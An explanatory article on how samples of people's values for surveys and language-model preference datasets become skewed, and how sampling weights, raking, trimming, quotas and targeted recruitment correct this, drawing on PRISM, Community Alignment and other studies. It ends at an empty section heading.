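# Sampling weights and demographic controls for representative data on human values

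## How collections of human values become skewed

A value dataset is a collection of people's answers, ratings or choices, gathered to show what those people value. Some value datasets are opinion surveys, in which an interviewer might ask which qualities, such as obedience or independence, children should learn at home. Others come from the developers of language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers that people preferred. In both cases, hundreds or thousands of participants stand in for the target population, the far larger group whose values the researchers want to describe.

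The participants in a collection of human values rarely match the make-up of the population they represent. To measure the mismatch, researchers divide the population into strata, which are groups with shared characteristics, such as women over 60 without a degree. They compare each stratum's share of the participants with a benchmark for its share of the population, usually taken from a census or a carefully drawn survey. If a stratum is under-represented, researchers can recruit more people from it, or they can multiply each of its answers by a sampling weight, a number greater than one chosen to bring the stratum's share up to the benchmark. How well either remedy works depends on how those people came to be missing.

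### Random draws and volunteers

For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random, for example from a register of addresses, so they know each person's chance of selection. They can then calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population by luck alone. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. Researchers therefore have to assume something about why these people volunteered and others did not, and a wrong assumption can bias the results.

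The large international surveys of values follow the first model. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. In the 2017–2022 round, the two programmes shared a core questionnaire. Both use trained face-to-face interviewers, translations into widely spoken languages, and nationally representative samples, typically of at least 1,200 people per country. Random selection also works online if the organisers draw the members of a panel instead of letting them sign up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 US adults on such a panel about AI in June and July 2026, and still weighted the results to national benchmarks for age, sex, race, education and region. Weighting is useful even after random selection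 because the people selected can refuse to take part.

Developers cannot simply train on these surveys, because respondents choose among short fixed answers and almost nothing in the questionnaires resembles a conversation with a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues had to use language models to turn the survey replies into invented dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For ratings of real model answers, developers have mostly used opt-in samples of crowdworkers, people who sign up on a website to do small paid tasks.

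### Who took part in PRISM

PRISM is a dataset of such ratings meant to draw on a wider pool of people, so it gives a fair idea of what careful recruitment can do with volunteers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a crowdwork platform for research studies. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and about how an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked them to have six conversations with language models and score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The work took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

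In the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific could supply samples of at least 300 people matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For 33 other countries, Kirk and colleagues opened separate studies and set quotas so that each region of the world would have a similar number of participants, balancing the genders where they could. Without the quotas, people from the countries with the most active workers would have filled most of the places.

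The participants were born in 75 countries and live in 38, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample "still skews White, Western and educated", and everyone in it speaks English. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that more than 65% of the participants are white and over 40% come from the two census-matched countries. The second figure follows almost entirely from the design, since the two census-matched samples of 300 make up 600 of the 1,500 participants. Whether this is a fault depends on the target population. The British sample suits a study of British adults, but if the target is humanity, the design heavily overrepresents the two countries, where only about 5% of people live, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge.

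Matching a sample to the census does not correct for traits left out of the match. Education was not among the three traits used for the census-matched samples, and participants in the dataset as a whole were more educated than the population. Even on the matched traits, the researchers later found that their participants differed somewhat from recent census figures, and they could only partly correct for this.

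PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found that some groups were significantly more likely than others to raise certain topics, though every topic drew a mixed set of people. So when a group is missing from a dataset like this, some of the questions its members would have asked the model are probably missing too, and a table of ages and ethnicities would not show that.

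### Where people drop out

Online studies miss people without internet access, whom door-to-door interviewers can reach. Money alone has not closed this gap quickly. Starting in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting the public about AI. According to The Decoder, one lesson was that recruiting across the digital divide remained difficult and might need further investment.

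Few people who are online have joined a crowdwork platform, and those who have are clustered in certain places. Outside the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues found Prolific's workers concentrated in Europe and North America, and they could open a national study only where the platform had more than one eligible worker. Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem in 2026, when they wanted people in five countries to judge whether a model's answers were typical of local values. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so they ran the test only in India, Brazil and Japan.

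Language requirements exclude more people. PRISM was open only to English speakers, and in much of the world, requiring English in effect also requires a certain kind of schooling.

Data collections then lose the people who don't want to take part. This loss is the hardest to study, because somebody who scrolls past an invitation leaves no record of why. Indifference is only part of the explanation. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never use chatbots and found that many wanted to learn but had nobody to show them, or struggled with each new piece of technology. Such people seem unlikely to volunteer for an hour of rating chatbot answers, whatever they think of AI.

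Finally, a collection can become skewed when some participants start but do not finish. Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on from the survey to the conversations. The other 104, about 7%, described themselves and what they want in the survey but gave no ratings.

These losses multiply. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a group that pass each of the five steps, counting only those who passed the previous step, then a member's chance of ending up in the finished data is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. A group that passes every step 80% as often as everybody else will have 0.8⁵ of their rate of inclusion, or about a third, although no single step looks alarming. A quota can correct this for the groups it names, because the researchers keep accepting people until they have enough members of each group. It doesn't affect which members of a group reach the stage where the quota applies.

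### Chatbot users among the raters

PRISM's quotas did not cover chatbot use. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues measured it among 500 people in the United States recruited through Prolific and found that fewer than 5% had never used a chat model. In the Pew Research Center survey they used as a benchmark, conducted that June, 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the share of people who had never used a chatbot was at least thirteen times higher in the country than on Prolific. If the sample were weighted to match the population, fewer than 25 participants would represent two-thirds of Americans.

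The two questions differ in a way that inflates the gap, because someone who uses Google's Gemini but has never tried ChatGPT counts in Pew's 66% but not in the 5%. The sample would still be skewed after correcting for this. Even if half of the people in Pew's figure had used some other chatbot, which seems far too many, 33% of the country would never have used one, compared with less than 5% of the raters. The pattern also appeared in 2023, when 84% of PRISM's participants said they had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product.

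An excess of chatbot users distorts a value dataset only if users and non-users want different things. To find out whether they do, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 230 people on Prolific, 136 who used chatbots rarely or never and 94 who used them at least a few times a week. Women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and people in rural areas were 40% less likely than people in cities. Education made a larger difference, while race, age and income made less. Infrequent users were over four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. The survey is small, and it measured priorities among tasks, which are not quite the same as moral or political values. But it suggests that raters who all use chatbots will under-report some needs.

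### The laboratories' own consultations

AI companies have begun to ask the public how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected. The company compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result. It acknowledges that the pool was small next to the world's population, that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias, and that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. OpenAI has since published a dataset from the study, CoVal, for other researchers. Pooling the rankings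 without adjustment would give a participant who completed 20 prompts four times the weight of one who completed 5.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by Claude during one week in December 2025. The 80,508 people who accepted came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, so the language barrier that limited PRISM almost disappeared. But the study included only people who already had an account, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had found enough value in AI to keep using it and were probably early adopters. About 23,000 of them came from North America and 15,000 from Western Europe, compared with 5,000 from South Asia and 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. The large sample reduces random error but does not correct the bias from interviewing only account holders.

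The second method aimed at the general public. Anthropic (2026) reported the first round of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey series, in which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Respondents came from YouGov's online panel, whose members sign up themselves, so this too is an opt-in sample, though a much more controlled one. YouGov set a target of about 1,000 people in most states and 500 in the smallest, with quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race. Some states missed these targets, with 232 respondents in Alaska and 1,902 in New York. The results were then weighted to match census figures.

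The survey covers internet users aged 16 and over, but its weights adjust the sample to match all residents in that age range. Offline people are therefore represented only by online people of the same age, gender, education, race and state. The national margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points does not account for any differences between the two groups.

The Public Record also gives the best evidence that chatbot use matters for the answers. AI taking jobs worried 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of people who do not use AI at all. A sample of heavy users would understate the worry, and weighting by education could make the estimate worse. The heaviest users are more often college-educated, so the weights would reduce the influence of graduates. But Americans with more education worried more about job loss, with a gap of nearly 10 points between the most and least educated.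 If the same holds among users, giving graduates less weight would further lower an estimate that is already too low.

### Three separate faults

A dataset can contain too few people from a group. Suppose women over 60 without a degree are scarce in a sample, but those who answered resemble those who did not. Their average is then roughly right, though uncertain because it rests on a handful of people. The overall result is skewed because it gives the group too little weight. Recruiting more of these women or giving each a larger weight corrects this skew.

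A sample can also include unrepresentative members of a group. A woman over 60 without a degree who has joined a crowdwork platform and enjoys rating chatbots may differ from most women of her age and schooling in the attitudes under study. If she does, giving her answers a larger weight amplifies the error, and recruiting more women from the same platform doesn't correct it. Zhou and colleagues had this problem in their research on people far from the technology. All their participants, including those who never use chatbots, had internet access and could use a computer or phone well enough to join the study, so the sample excluded the Americans furthest from the technology.

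Poor measurement can skew a collection even when the right people have answered. In Anthropic's interviews, about 25% of North American users raised jobs and the economy as a concern, while in the Public Record 64% of Americans worried about job loss. Some of that gap may reflect who took part, but the two projects also measured concern differently. The interviewees answered an open question, and software sorted their answers into categories. The survey respondents rated a list of 20 harms and counted as worried if they chose anything above the lowest point on a five-point scale. A similar problem appears within a single group of people in PRISM, where what participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with how they judged the models in conversation. Kirk and colleagues also warn that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings, since two people with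 the same opinion may give scores of 70 and 90.

Comparing participants with a census table reveals only one of the three problems, a shortage of people from some demographic groups. It can't show whether the participants from each group represent that group well, or whether the questions were bad.

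## Weighting answers by demographic group

Sampling weights can correct for having too few people from some group. Each person's weight depends on how likely they were to be included in the data, which is easiest to work out for a probability sample.

### Known chances of selection

A hypothetical town has 100,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are graduates and 70,000 are not. All later figures about graduates and non-graduates are also invented. Researchers want to know how many of these adults agree that children should learn obedience before independence. They randomly select 600 graduates and 400 non-graduates from the town's register. Everyone selected replies, and 240 graduates and 280 non-graduates agree.

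Each graduate had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each graduate in the sample represents 50 in the town. Each non-graduate had a 1 in 175 chance, so each one in the sample represents 175. The researchers therefore estimate that 240 × 50 + 280 × 175 = 61,000 people agree, or 61% of the town.

In inverse-probability weighting, the estimated population total is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over everyone in the sample, where πᵢ is person i's chance of being selected and yᵢ is their answer (here 1 for agreeing and 0 for anything else). Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952, and it is named after them. It is right on average over repeated samples because person i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the total with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing. Their average contribution is therefore πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, which is what they would add to a full census.

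This argument applies to any question, so one set of weights serves every question in a survey, as Haziza and Beaumont (2017) point out in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*. It holds only if everyone has some chance of selection. Someone without internet access has no chance of entering an online survey and adds nothing to the total, however often the researchers repeat the draw.

A weighted estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a single sample. Haziza and Beaumont simulated 10,000 samples of 50 from a population of 1,000 whose members had very unequal chances of selection. When those chances had a correlation of 0.5 with the quantity being measured, the variance of the weighted estimate was nearly five times that of the unweighted one. Weighting was still more accurate overall, because the unweighted estimate was biased. At correlations below about 0.4, the unweighted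 estimate was more accurate despite its bias. Larger samples would favour weighting.

### Volunteers

Now suppose that the same 1,000 people had volunteered through a website. Nobody knows their chances of taking part, so there is nothing to invert. The researchers do know from the census that graduates make up 30% of the population, and they can compare that with the 60% in their sample. Post-stratification gives everyone in a stratum the same weight:

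weight = population share ÷ sample share

| Invented example | Respondents | Sample share | Population share | Weight | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 600 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Non-graduates | 400 | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 70% |

Without weights, 520 of the 1,000 respondents agree, or 52%. With them, the estimate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 70% = 61%.

The weights of 0.5 and 1.75 are the town's 50 and 175 divided by 100, so the arithmetic is the same, but the justification is different. The random draw ensured that the 400 non-graduates differed from the town's other 69,600 only by chance. With volunteers, the researchers have to assume this. Post-stratification works if, within each stratum, the people who answer resemble those who don't. More exactly, weighting eliminates the bias if the respondents in each stratum are a random sample of that stratum (Little and Vartivarian,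 2005, *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*). Statisticians then call the missing answers "missing at random", which is a confusing name because graduates can still volunteer far more often than everyone else.

For weighting to work, respondents need to resemble the rest of their demographic group only in how they would answer the question under study. Non-graduates who volunteer may have faster internet connections than other non-graduates, but this doesn't bias the estimate unless people with fast connections think differently about obedience. The same dataset can therefore meet this condition for some questions but not others. Researchers can't check the condition from the survey alone, because they don't have answers from the people who didn't respond. When it isn't met, weighting can make the estimate worse.

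### The cost in precision

Weighted estimates lean harder on some people than on others, so they usually fluctuate more from sample to sample. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a widely used approximation of the loss. It leads to this formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In the invented example, the weights add up to 600 × 0.5 + 400 × 1.75 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 600 × 0.25 + 400 × 3.0625 = 1,375. The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,375, or about 727. By this measure, the weighted survey of 1,000 volunteers is as precise as a simple random sample of 727 people.

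Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives 727 for every question in the survey. Little and Vartivarian show that it works well when the strata have little to do with the answer and misleads when they predict it. In the example they do predict it, since agreement is 40% in one stratum and 70% in the other. The variance of the post-stratified estimate is the sum, over the strata, of

(population share)² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

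where p is the share of the stratum's respondents who agree and n is their number. This comes to 0.09 × 0.24 ÷ 600 + 0.49 × 0.21 ÷ 400, or about 0.000293. A simple random sample from a population in which 61% agree would need about 811 people to reach the same variance.

The formula undercounts here because it treats the 30-point gap between graduates and non-graduates as a source of random error, which post-stratification has removed. Graduates receive 30% of the total weight however many of them are in the sample, so only disagreement within each stratum still adds random error. In other cases, the strata can predict answers so well that weighting makes the estimate more precise than the raw average.

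Weighting increases the 95% margin of error from ±3.1 percentage points to ±3.4, a small loss of precision compared with the 9-point change in the estimate. Neither margin accounts for bias. If the volunteers do resemble the rest of their strata, the raw 52% is biased, even though its margin of error is smaller.

### Too many strata

Graduates and non-graduates are crude groups, but dividing them too finely leaves some strata with few or no respondents. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education, five ethnic groups and four regions make 2 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 strata, more than there are people in the example, so at least 200 would be empty. An empty stratum has no answers to multiply, and calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. A stratum with one respondent is hardly better, because that person's answers would represent everyone in that part of the population.

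Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, advises having at least 50 respondents in every stratum, which would limit a survey of 1,000 people to 20 strata. He accepts crossing two demographic variables but thinks crossing more is too ambitious for most surveys with fewer than several thousand participants. Even a few strata can be too many if people in one of them rarely respond. Little and Vartivarian simulated surveys with ten strata, and in one set-up they had to discard 134 simulated samples because a stratum had no respondents.

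The usual remedy is to merge strata. When the Pew Research Center crossed demographic variables in a study of weighting methods, it combined the two youngest age groups, for instance, and reduced race and ethnicity to white and non-white. But everyone in a merged stratum gets the same correction. If the sample has too many Asian Americans and too few Black Americans, giving all non-white people the same weight leaves that imbalance in place.

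### Raking

Raking does not require a full cross-classification. Researchers supply separate population totals for each variable, such as education and age, and adjust the weights to match first one set of totals and then the other. The second adjustment usually disturbs the first, so they repeat the cycle until both sets fit. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the procedure in 1940. Kolenikov notes that most surveys that claim to have post-stratified on five variables actually raked on them.

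The invented sample contains 400 graduates under 50, 200 graduates aged 50 or over, and 200 non-graduates in each age group. In the population, 30% are graduates and 50% are under 50. The table shows how the weighted number of people in each group changes.

| Invented example | Graduates under 50 | Graduates 50+ | Non-graduates under 50 | Non-graduates 50+ | All graduates (target 300) | All under 50 (target 500) |
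|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Match education | 200 | 100 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 550 |
| Match age | 182 | 111 | 318 | 389 | 293 | 500 |
| Match education again | 186 | 114 | 315 | 385 | 300 | 501 |
| Final | 186 | 114 | 314 | 386 | 300 | 500 |

Matching education halves the graduates' weights and multiplies the non-graduates' weights by 1.75, as before. The weighted number of people under 50 is then 550, so the next step multiplies their weights by 500/550 and the older people's weights by 500/450. This leaves slightly too few graduates, but another round brings both totals to within about one person of their targets. Raking can take many more rounds with more variables or very small categories, and it never converges if the targets contradict one another.

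Each final weight is the product of one factor for education and one for age. Among both graduates and non-graduates, a person under 50 gets about 0.81 times the weight of an older person. Raking has no separate factor for young graduates, so it ignores interactions between age and education and preserves the association between them found in the sample.

Suppose the population has only 80 older graduates per thousand people, while the raked sample has 114. Because raking keeps the age and education totals right, the raked sample also has 34 too few younger graduates, 34 too many younger non-graduates and 34 too few older non-graduates. These errors cancel in the overall estimate only if age shifts agreement by the same amount among graduates and non-graduates. Suppose instead that agreement is 35% among younger graduates, 50% among older graduates, 75% among younger non-graduates and 65%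 among older non-graduates, which fits the 40% and 70% given earlier. Raking then estimates overall agreement at 60.9%, whereas weighting by the four true shares gives 60.0%.

That is a modest error for a rather strong interaction. The error was also small in Kolenikov's example, an imaginary survey of 28,500 university alumni. He raked on type of degree and year of graduation, and the weighted total for each of the four combinations was off by about 46 people, in groups of 3,000 to 12,000. A researcher who expects a particular interaction to matter, and has the population figures for it, can add that combination to the raking targets. The Pew researchers did so for every pair of their demographic variables.

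### Trimming

Post-stratification and raking can produce a few very large weights. Trimming caps them and spreads the excess over the other respondents. The sample then no longer matches its benchmarks exactly, so the estimate may be biased, but it depends less on a handful of people. Statisticians compare the added bias with the reduction in variance using the mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance.

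A hypothetical stratum makes up 8% of the population but has only two respondents in a sample of 1,000. Each needs a weight of 40, so if one of them gave the other answer, the national estimate would move by 4 points. If opinion in the stratum is evenly split, the random selection of respondents adds a typical error of 2.8 points. Trimming the weights to a maximum of 10 reduces that error to 0.7 points. It also cuts the stratum's share of the total weight from 8% to 2%, which adds a bias of 0.6 points if its members differ from everyone else by 10 points. The mean squared error from this stratum still falls from 8.0 to about 0.9, so trimming is clearly worthwhile here.

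The same trimming does harm when applied to the graduates and non-graduates. Capping the non-graduates' weight at 1.5 reduces their share of the total weight from 70% to 60%, which lowers the estimate from 61% to 58%. This adds 3 points of bias, while the typical random error falls only from 1.7 points to 1.6. The effective sample size by Kish's formula still rises from 727 to 857. A rise in effective sample size is therefore a poor guide to whether to trim, because it reflects the gain in precision but not the bias.

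Researchers can also build the limits into the weighting itself. Haziza and Beaumont give examples of ranges used in practice, where the adjustment multiplies a person's starting weight by between 0.5 and 2, or by between 0.25 and 4. The weights still match the benchmarks if a solution exists within the limits, which is less likely when the range is tighter.

### Which variables to weight by

All this machinery is only as good as the variables behind it. For two strata, the effect of weighting on the estimate is a simple product:

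change in estimate = (population share − sample share of one stratum) × (difference in agreement between the two strata)

For non-graduates in the invented example, this is (0.70 − 0.40) × (70 − 40) = 9 points. If either difference is zero, weighting changes nothing. Weighting on a variable can therefore remove bias only if the variable predicts both who takes part and what they answer.

Weighting by a variable that predicts participation but not answers makes an estimate less precise without reducing its bias. If 52% of both graduates and non-graduates had agreed, weighting would have left the estimate at 52% and widened the margin of error from ±3.1 to ±3.6 points. Kish's effective sample size of 727 would have been correct in that case.

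Weighting by a variable that predicts people's answers but not whether they take part reduces the variance without changing the bias. Suppose that men and women are equally likely to take part but hold different views. Some samples will still contain 53% women by chance, and weighting by sex corrects for this.

Little and Vartivarian tested these cases on simulated surveys of 2,000 people, about half of whom responded. The true average was about 26. The table shows root mean squared errors, which combine bias and random error.

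| What the variable predicts | Effect on bias | Effect on variance | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Only who responds | None | Rises | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Only the answer | None | Falls | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Both | Falls | Falls | 7.02 | 0.42 |

The variable in the third row was slightly related to response, so part of that improvement comes from removing a small bias. Little and Vartivarian conclude that predicting the answer matters more than predicting response, though the latter is also useful. This runs against the natural habit of first correcting a shortage of some group in the sample, whether or not that group thinks differently.

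A value dataset usually contains many questions, and a variable that predicts one answer may be irrelevant to another. Little and Vartivarian tried estimating the mean squared error for each question and weighting only when that lowered the estimate. This rule performed best overall in their simulations, but it was much less effective at screening out useless weights. When the variable predicted whether people responded but not what they answered, the rule gave an error of 0.62, closer to the 0.70 from always weighting than to the 0.46 from never weighting.

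The choice of weighting variables matters in real opt-in samples. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared answers from more than 30,000 interviews with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, on matters such as voting, smoking and household size. The Pew Research Center had collected the interviews from three online panels in 2016. The unweighted estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced the average error only to 7.6 points. Adding party, political ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it by a further 1.4 points.

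Adding the political variables helped most on questions whose answers they predicted. On questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weights. Demographic weights reduced this by 2.9 points, and adding the political variables brought it down to 10.6. On questions about personal finances, adding the political variables made the estimates slightly worse. More elaborate statistical methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. With raking on both sets of variables, the average error was 6.3 points whether the sample size was 2,000 or 8,000.

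These benchmarks are mostly facts about people's lives, and no census records what a population thinks about obedience. Mercer and colleagues found that estimates of attitudes can also depend on which variables are used for weighting. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46% when they added political variables to the demographic ones. The second figure is probably more accurate, since the panels had too many Democrats, but there was no benchmark to confirm it.

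Chatbot use is related both to who rates models on Prolific and to worry about jobs, so it looks like a good weighting variable for surveys about AI, but very few people on Prolific are non-users. Taking the figures at face value, each non-user in Zhou and colleagues' sample of 500 would need a weight of at least 13, and the effective sample size by Kish's formula would fall to 57 at best. Capping the weights at 3 would keep it above 400 but leave non-users, who are two-thirds of the country, with about 15% of the total weight.

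## Recruiting the people a dataset is missing

Adding 100 people who have never used a chatbot to the Prolific sample of 500 would cut each non-user's weight from about 13 to about 3. The effective sample size by Kish's formula would rise from 57 to 268, with a sample only 20% larger. But recruiting people costs far more than reweighting an existing sample, so researchers have to decide whom to recruit and how many.

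### Quotas and stratified samples

A quota is a fixed number of places for a group. In the invented population, where 30% of adults are graduates, researchers recruiting 1,000 people could set quotas of 300 graduates and 700 non-graduates. They would accept volunteers as they arrive and turn graduates away once 300 have taken part. PRISM's regional quotas worked the same way.

A proportionate stratified sample has the same 300 graduates and 700 non-graduates, but the researchers draw them at random from a list of each group, so they know everyone's chance of selection. Under a quota, places go to whoever responds first, and those people may not be typical of their group.

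Stratifying also makes a random sample more precise. A simple random sample of 1,000 could contain 270 or 330 graduates by chance, and because graduates are less likely to agree that obedience should come before independence, having too many of them lowers the estimate. Fixing the number at 300 removes this error. The variance of the estimate falls from 0.000238 to 0.000219, the same improvement as adding 86 people to a simple random sample.

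Separate quotas for several variables can still leave gaps. Suppose half the population is under 50, and researchers set separate quotas for age and education. They could fill both with 300 younger graduates, 200 younger non-graduates, 500 older non-graduates and no older graduates. Setting a quota for each combination prevents this, but the number of combinations grows as quickly as the number of strata in weighting, and researchers may never find enough people for the rarest ones.

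### How many people to take from each group

In a disproportionate stratified sample, some groups make up a larger share of the sample than of the population. Researchers often do this to describe a small group more precisely. A minority that makes up 5% of the population gets 50 places in a proportionate sample of 1,000, and if its members are evenly split on a question, the standard error of their figure is 7 percentage points. With 200 of the 1,000 places, it is 3.5 points. For national figures, researchers must then weight the minority back down to 5%, which reduces the effective sample size for the whole population from 1,000 to 877.

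Researchers can also use unequal shares to make the overall estimate more precise. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the allocation that minimises its variance for a given total number of people:

people from a stratum ∝ population share of the stratum × spread of its answers

The more a group's members differ in their answers, as measured by the standard deviation, the more people it takes to describe the group. If they all give the same answer, one person is enough.

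For a yes/no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. If 40% of graduates and 70% of non-graduates say yes, the standard deviations are 0.490 and 0.458. Multiplying these by the groups' population shares gives 0.3 × 0.490 = 0.147 and 0.7 × 0.458 = 0.321, so graduates should make up 0.147 ÷ (0.147 + 0.321), or about 31% of the sample. In a sample of 1,000, that means 314 graduates instead of 300, which improves precision about as much as adding one person to the sample.

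Neyman allocation helps little with yes/no questions because the spread of answers is usually similar across groups. The standard deviation is 0.5 when a group is evenly split and still 0.4 when 80% of its members agree. It differs greatly between groups only when one of them is close to unanimous. If 50% of graduates but only 5% of non-graduates agreed, graduates should make up half of the sample, which would improve precision as much as adding 18% more people to a proportionate sample. Neyman allocation is more useful for amounts, such as how much money people would give to charity, which can vary far more in one group than in another.

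A value dataset contains many questions, and the best way to divide the sample among groups for one question may be poor for another. Unless the researchers care about one question above all, a proportionate sample is a sensible compromise.

If some people cost more to recruit, the formula divides each stratum's figure by the square root of the cost per person. Suppose each non-graduate costs four times as much to recruit as a graduate. The most precise estimate for a fixed budget then comes from a sample that is 48% graduates. So a research team can have good reason to recruit fewer hard-to-reach people than their share of the population, provided it weights them up afterwards.

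### Adding 500 people to the example

Suppose the researchers can afford to add 500 people to the 1,000 volunteers in the invented example. They could reopen the study to everyone and get the same mix as before (300 graduates and 200 non-graduates), or they could admit only non-graduates.

| Invented example | Graduates | Non-graduates | Weights | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
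| Original sample | 600 | 400 | 0.5 and 1.75 | 727 | ±3.4 points |
| 500 more in the old mix | 900 | 600 | 0.5 and 1.75 | 1,091 | ±2.7 points |
| 500 more non-graduates | 600 | 900 | 0.75 and 1.17 | 1,440 | ±2.4 points |

To reach an effective sample size of 1,440 with the old mix, the researchers would have to add 980 people instead of 500.

The advantage is greatest at the start. One more person in a stratum that already has n respondents reduces the variance of the estimate by about

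(population share × spread ÷ n)²

At first, this makes a new non-graduate about 11 times as valuable as a new graduate. Once the sample has 900 non-graduates, a new one is only about twice as valuable. The values become equal at around 1,310 non-graduates, and from then on the researchers should recruit in Neyman's proportions.

Under either plan, the weighted estimate should stay near 61%, because the weights already gave non-graduates 70% of the total. The new recruits make the estimate more precise but don't reduce its bias.

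### Community Alignment's second wave

Researchers at Meta tried this kind of targeted recruitment in 2025, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For their dataset, Community Alignment, people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared four answers from a language model and picked the one they preferred. A data-labelling company hired the participants for $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The researchers gave the company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. They had only national figures for ethnicity, but they based the other targets on users of generative AI in each country, so even a perfect match would not have represented all adults.

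The first wave, in April and May 2025, missed the targets. The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely to do the work. Participants over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers ran a second wave in September and October, aimed at the groups under-represented in the first.

The two waves produced 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The mix of participants was still uneven. Men made up 69% of participants in India, where the target was 50%, and only 4% of Indian and 8% of French participants were 55 or older.

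Zhang and colleagues then selected a balanced subset in each country, using an algorithm developed for choosing the members of citizens' assemblies. The subsets contain 2,215 people: 775 in India, 575 in Brazil, 350 in the United States, 290 in Italy and 225 in France. Each category of age, gender and ethnicity is within 5 percentage points of its target, except for people aged 55 and over in France and Italy, who are within 10. These margins are loose for small groups, since a group that should make up 8% of a subset could make up only 4% and still be within the margin.

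The researchers had also planned to balance the subsets by education but gave up, partly because participants needed enough English to follow the instructions and explain their choices. In the balanced American subset, 77% of people had completed a degree or other post-secondary course, and 9% had no more than secondary schooling. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

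Leaving people out gives them a weight of zero and wastes their answers. The Indian sample has about 822 men and 359 women. Dropping men at random until the numbers are equal would leave 718 people, whereas weighting the two groups to count equally would keep everyone and give an effective sample size of about 1,000. A subset is easier to use, though, because anyone can analyse it or train a model on it without handling weights.

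Even in a demographically balanced sample, some participants can contribute many more answers than others. Half of the participants completed 26 conversations or fewer, but one completed 249. An analysis that counts every comparison equally would give that person almost ten times the influence of a typical participant.

### Active sampling

Zhang and colleagues based their second wave of recruitment on what the first had missed. Active sampling repeats this step many times. Researchers estimate each group's view, find the group that contributes most to the uncertainty of the overall result, recruit a few people from it, and update the estimates.

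In the invented example, non-graduates account for 88% of the variance of the original estimate, so the researchers recruit them first. If they apply the formula for the value of one more person after each round, they will recruit only non-graduates until the sample has about 1,310 of them. They end up with Neyman's proportions without knowing the spread of each group's answers in advance.

In the early rounds, researchers estimate each group's spread from a handful of answers, so the estimate can be wrong. If 70% of a group agree with a statement, there is a 17% chance that the first five people asked will all agree. The estimated spread is then zero, the group appears to need no more respondents, and the researchers never sample it again. They can prevent this by setting a minimum number of people per group, or by assuming some spread until the evidence is strong.

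The same loop can select questions as well as participants. HUMAINE, a project in which people compare language models, used it to choose which pairs of models to show.

A sample collected in this way is uneven by design, so researchers have to correct for that afterwards. Post-stratification is enough if the loop chooses only between groups and takes people within each group regardless of their views. But some loops also choose individuals according to their earlier answers. Suppose a platform can predict which non-graduates will disagree about obedience and invites them at twice the rate of other non-graduates. In the resulting sample, 46% of non-graduates disagree, although the true figure is 30%. Weighting by education cannot correct this, because it gives all non-graduates the same weight.

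Researchers can correct this by recording each person's chance of being invited at the time and weighting by its inverse, as they did with the random draw in the hypothetical town. People with twice the chance of an invitation get half the weight, and the estimate returns to 30%. A program that always invites the highest-ranked person gives everyone else a chance of zero, which no weight can correct, so it should make some of its invitations at random. With volunteers, these weights account only for who was invited, since nobody knows each person's chance of accepting.

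### Choosing annotators

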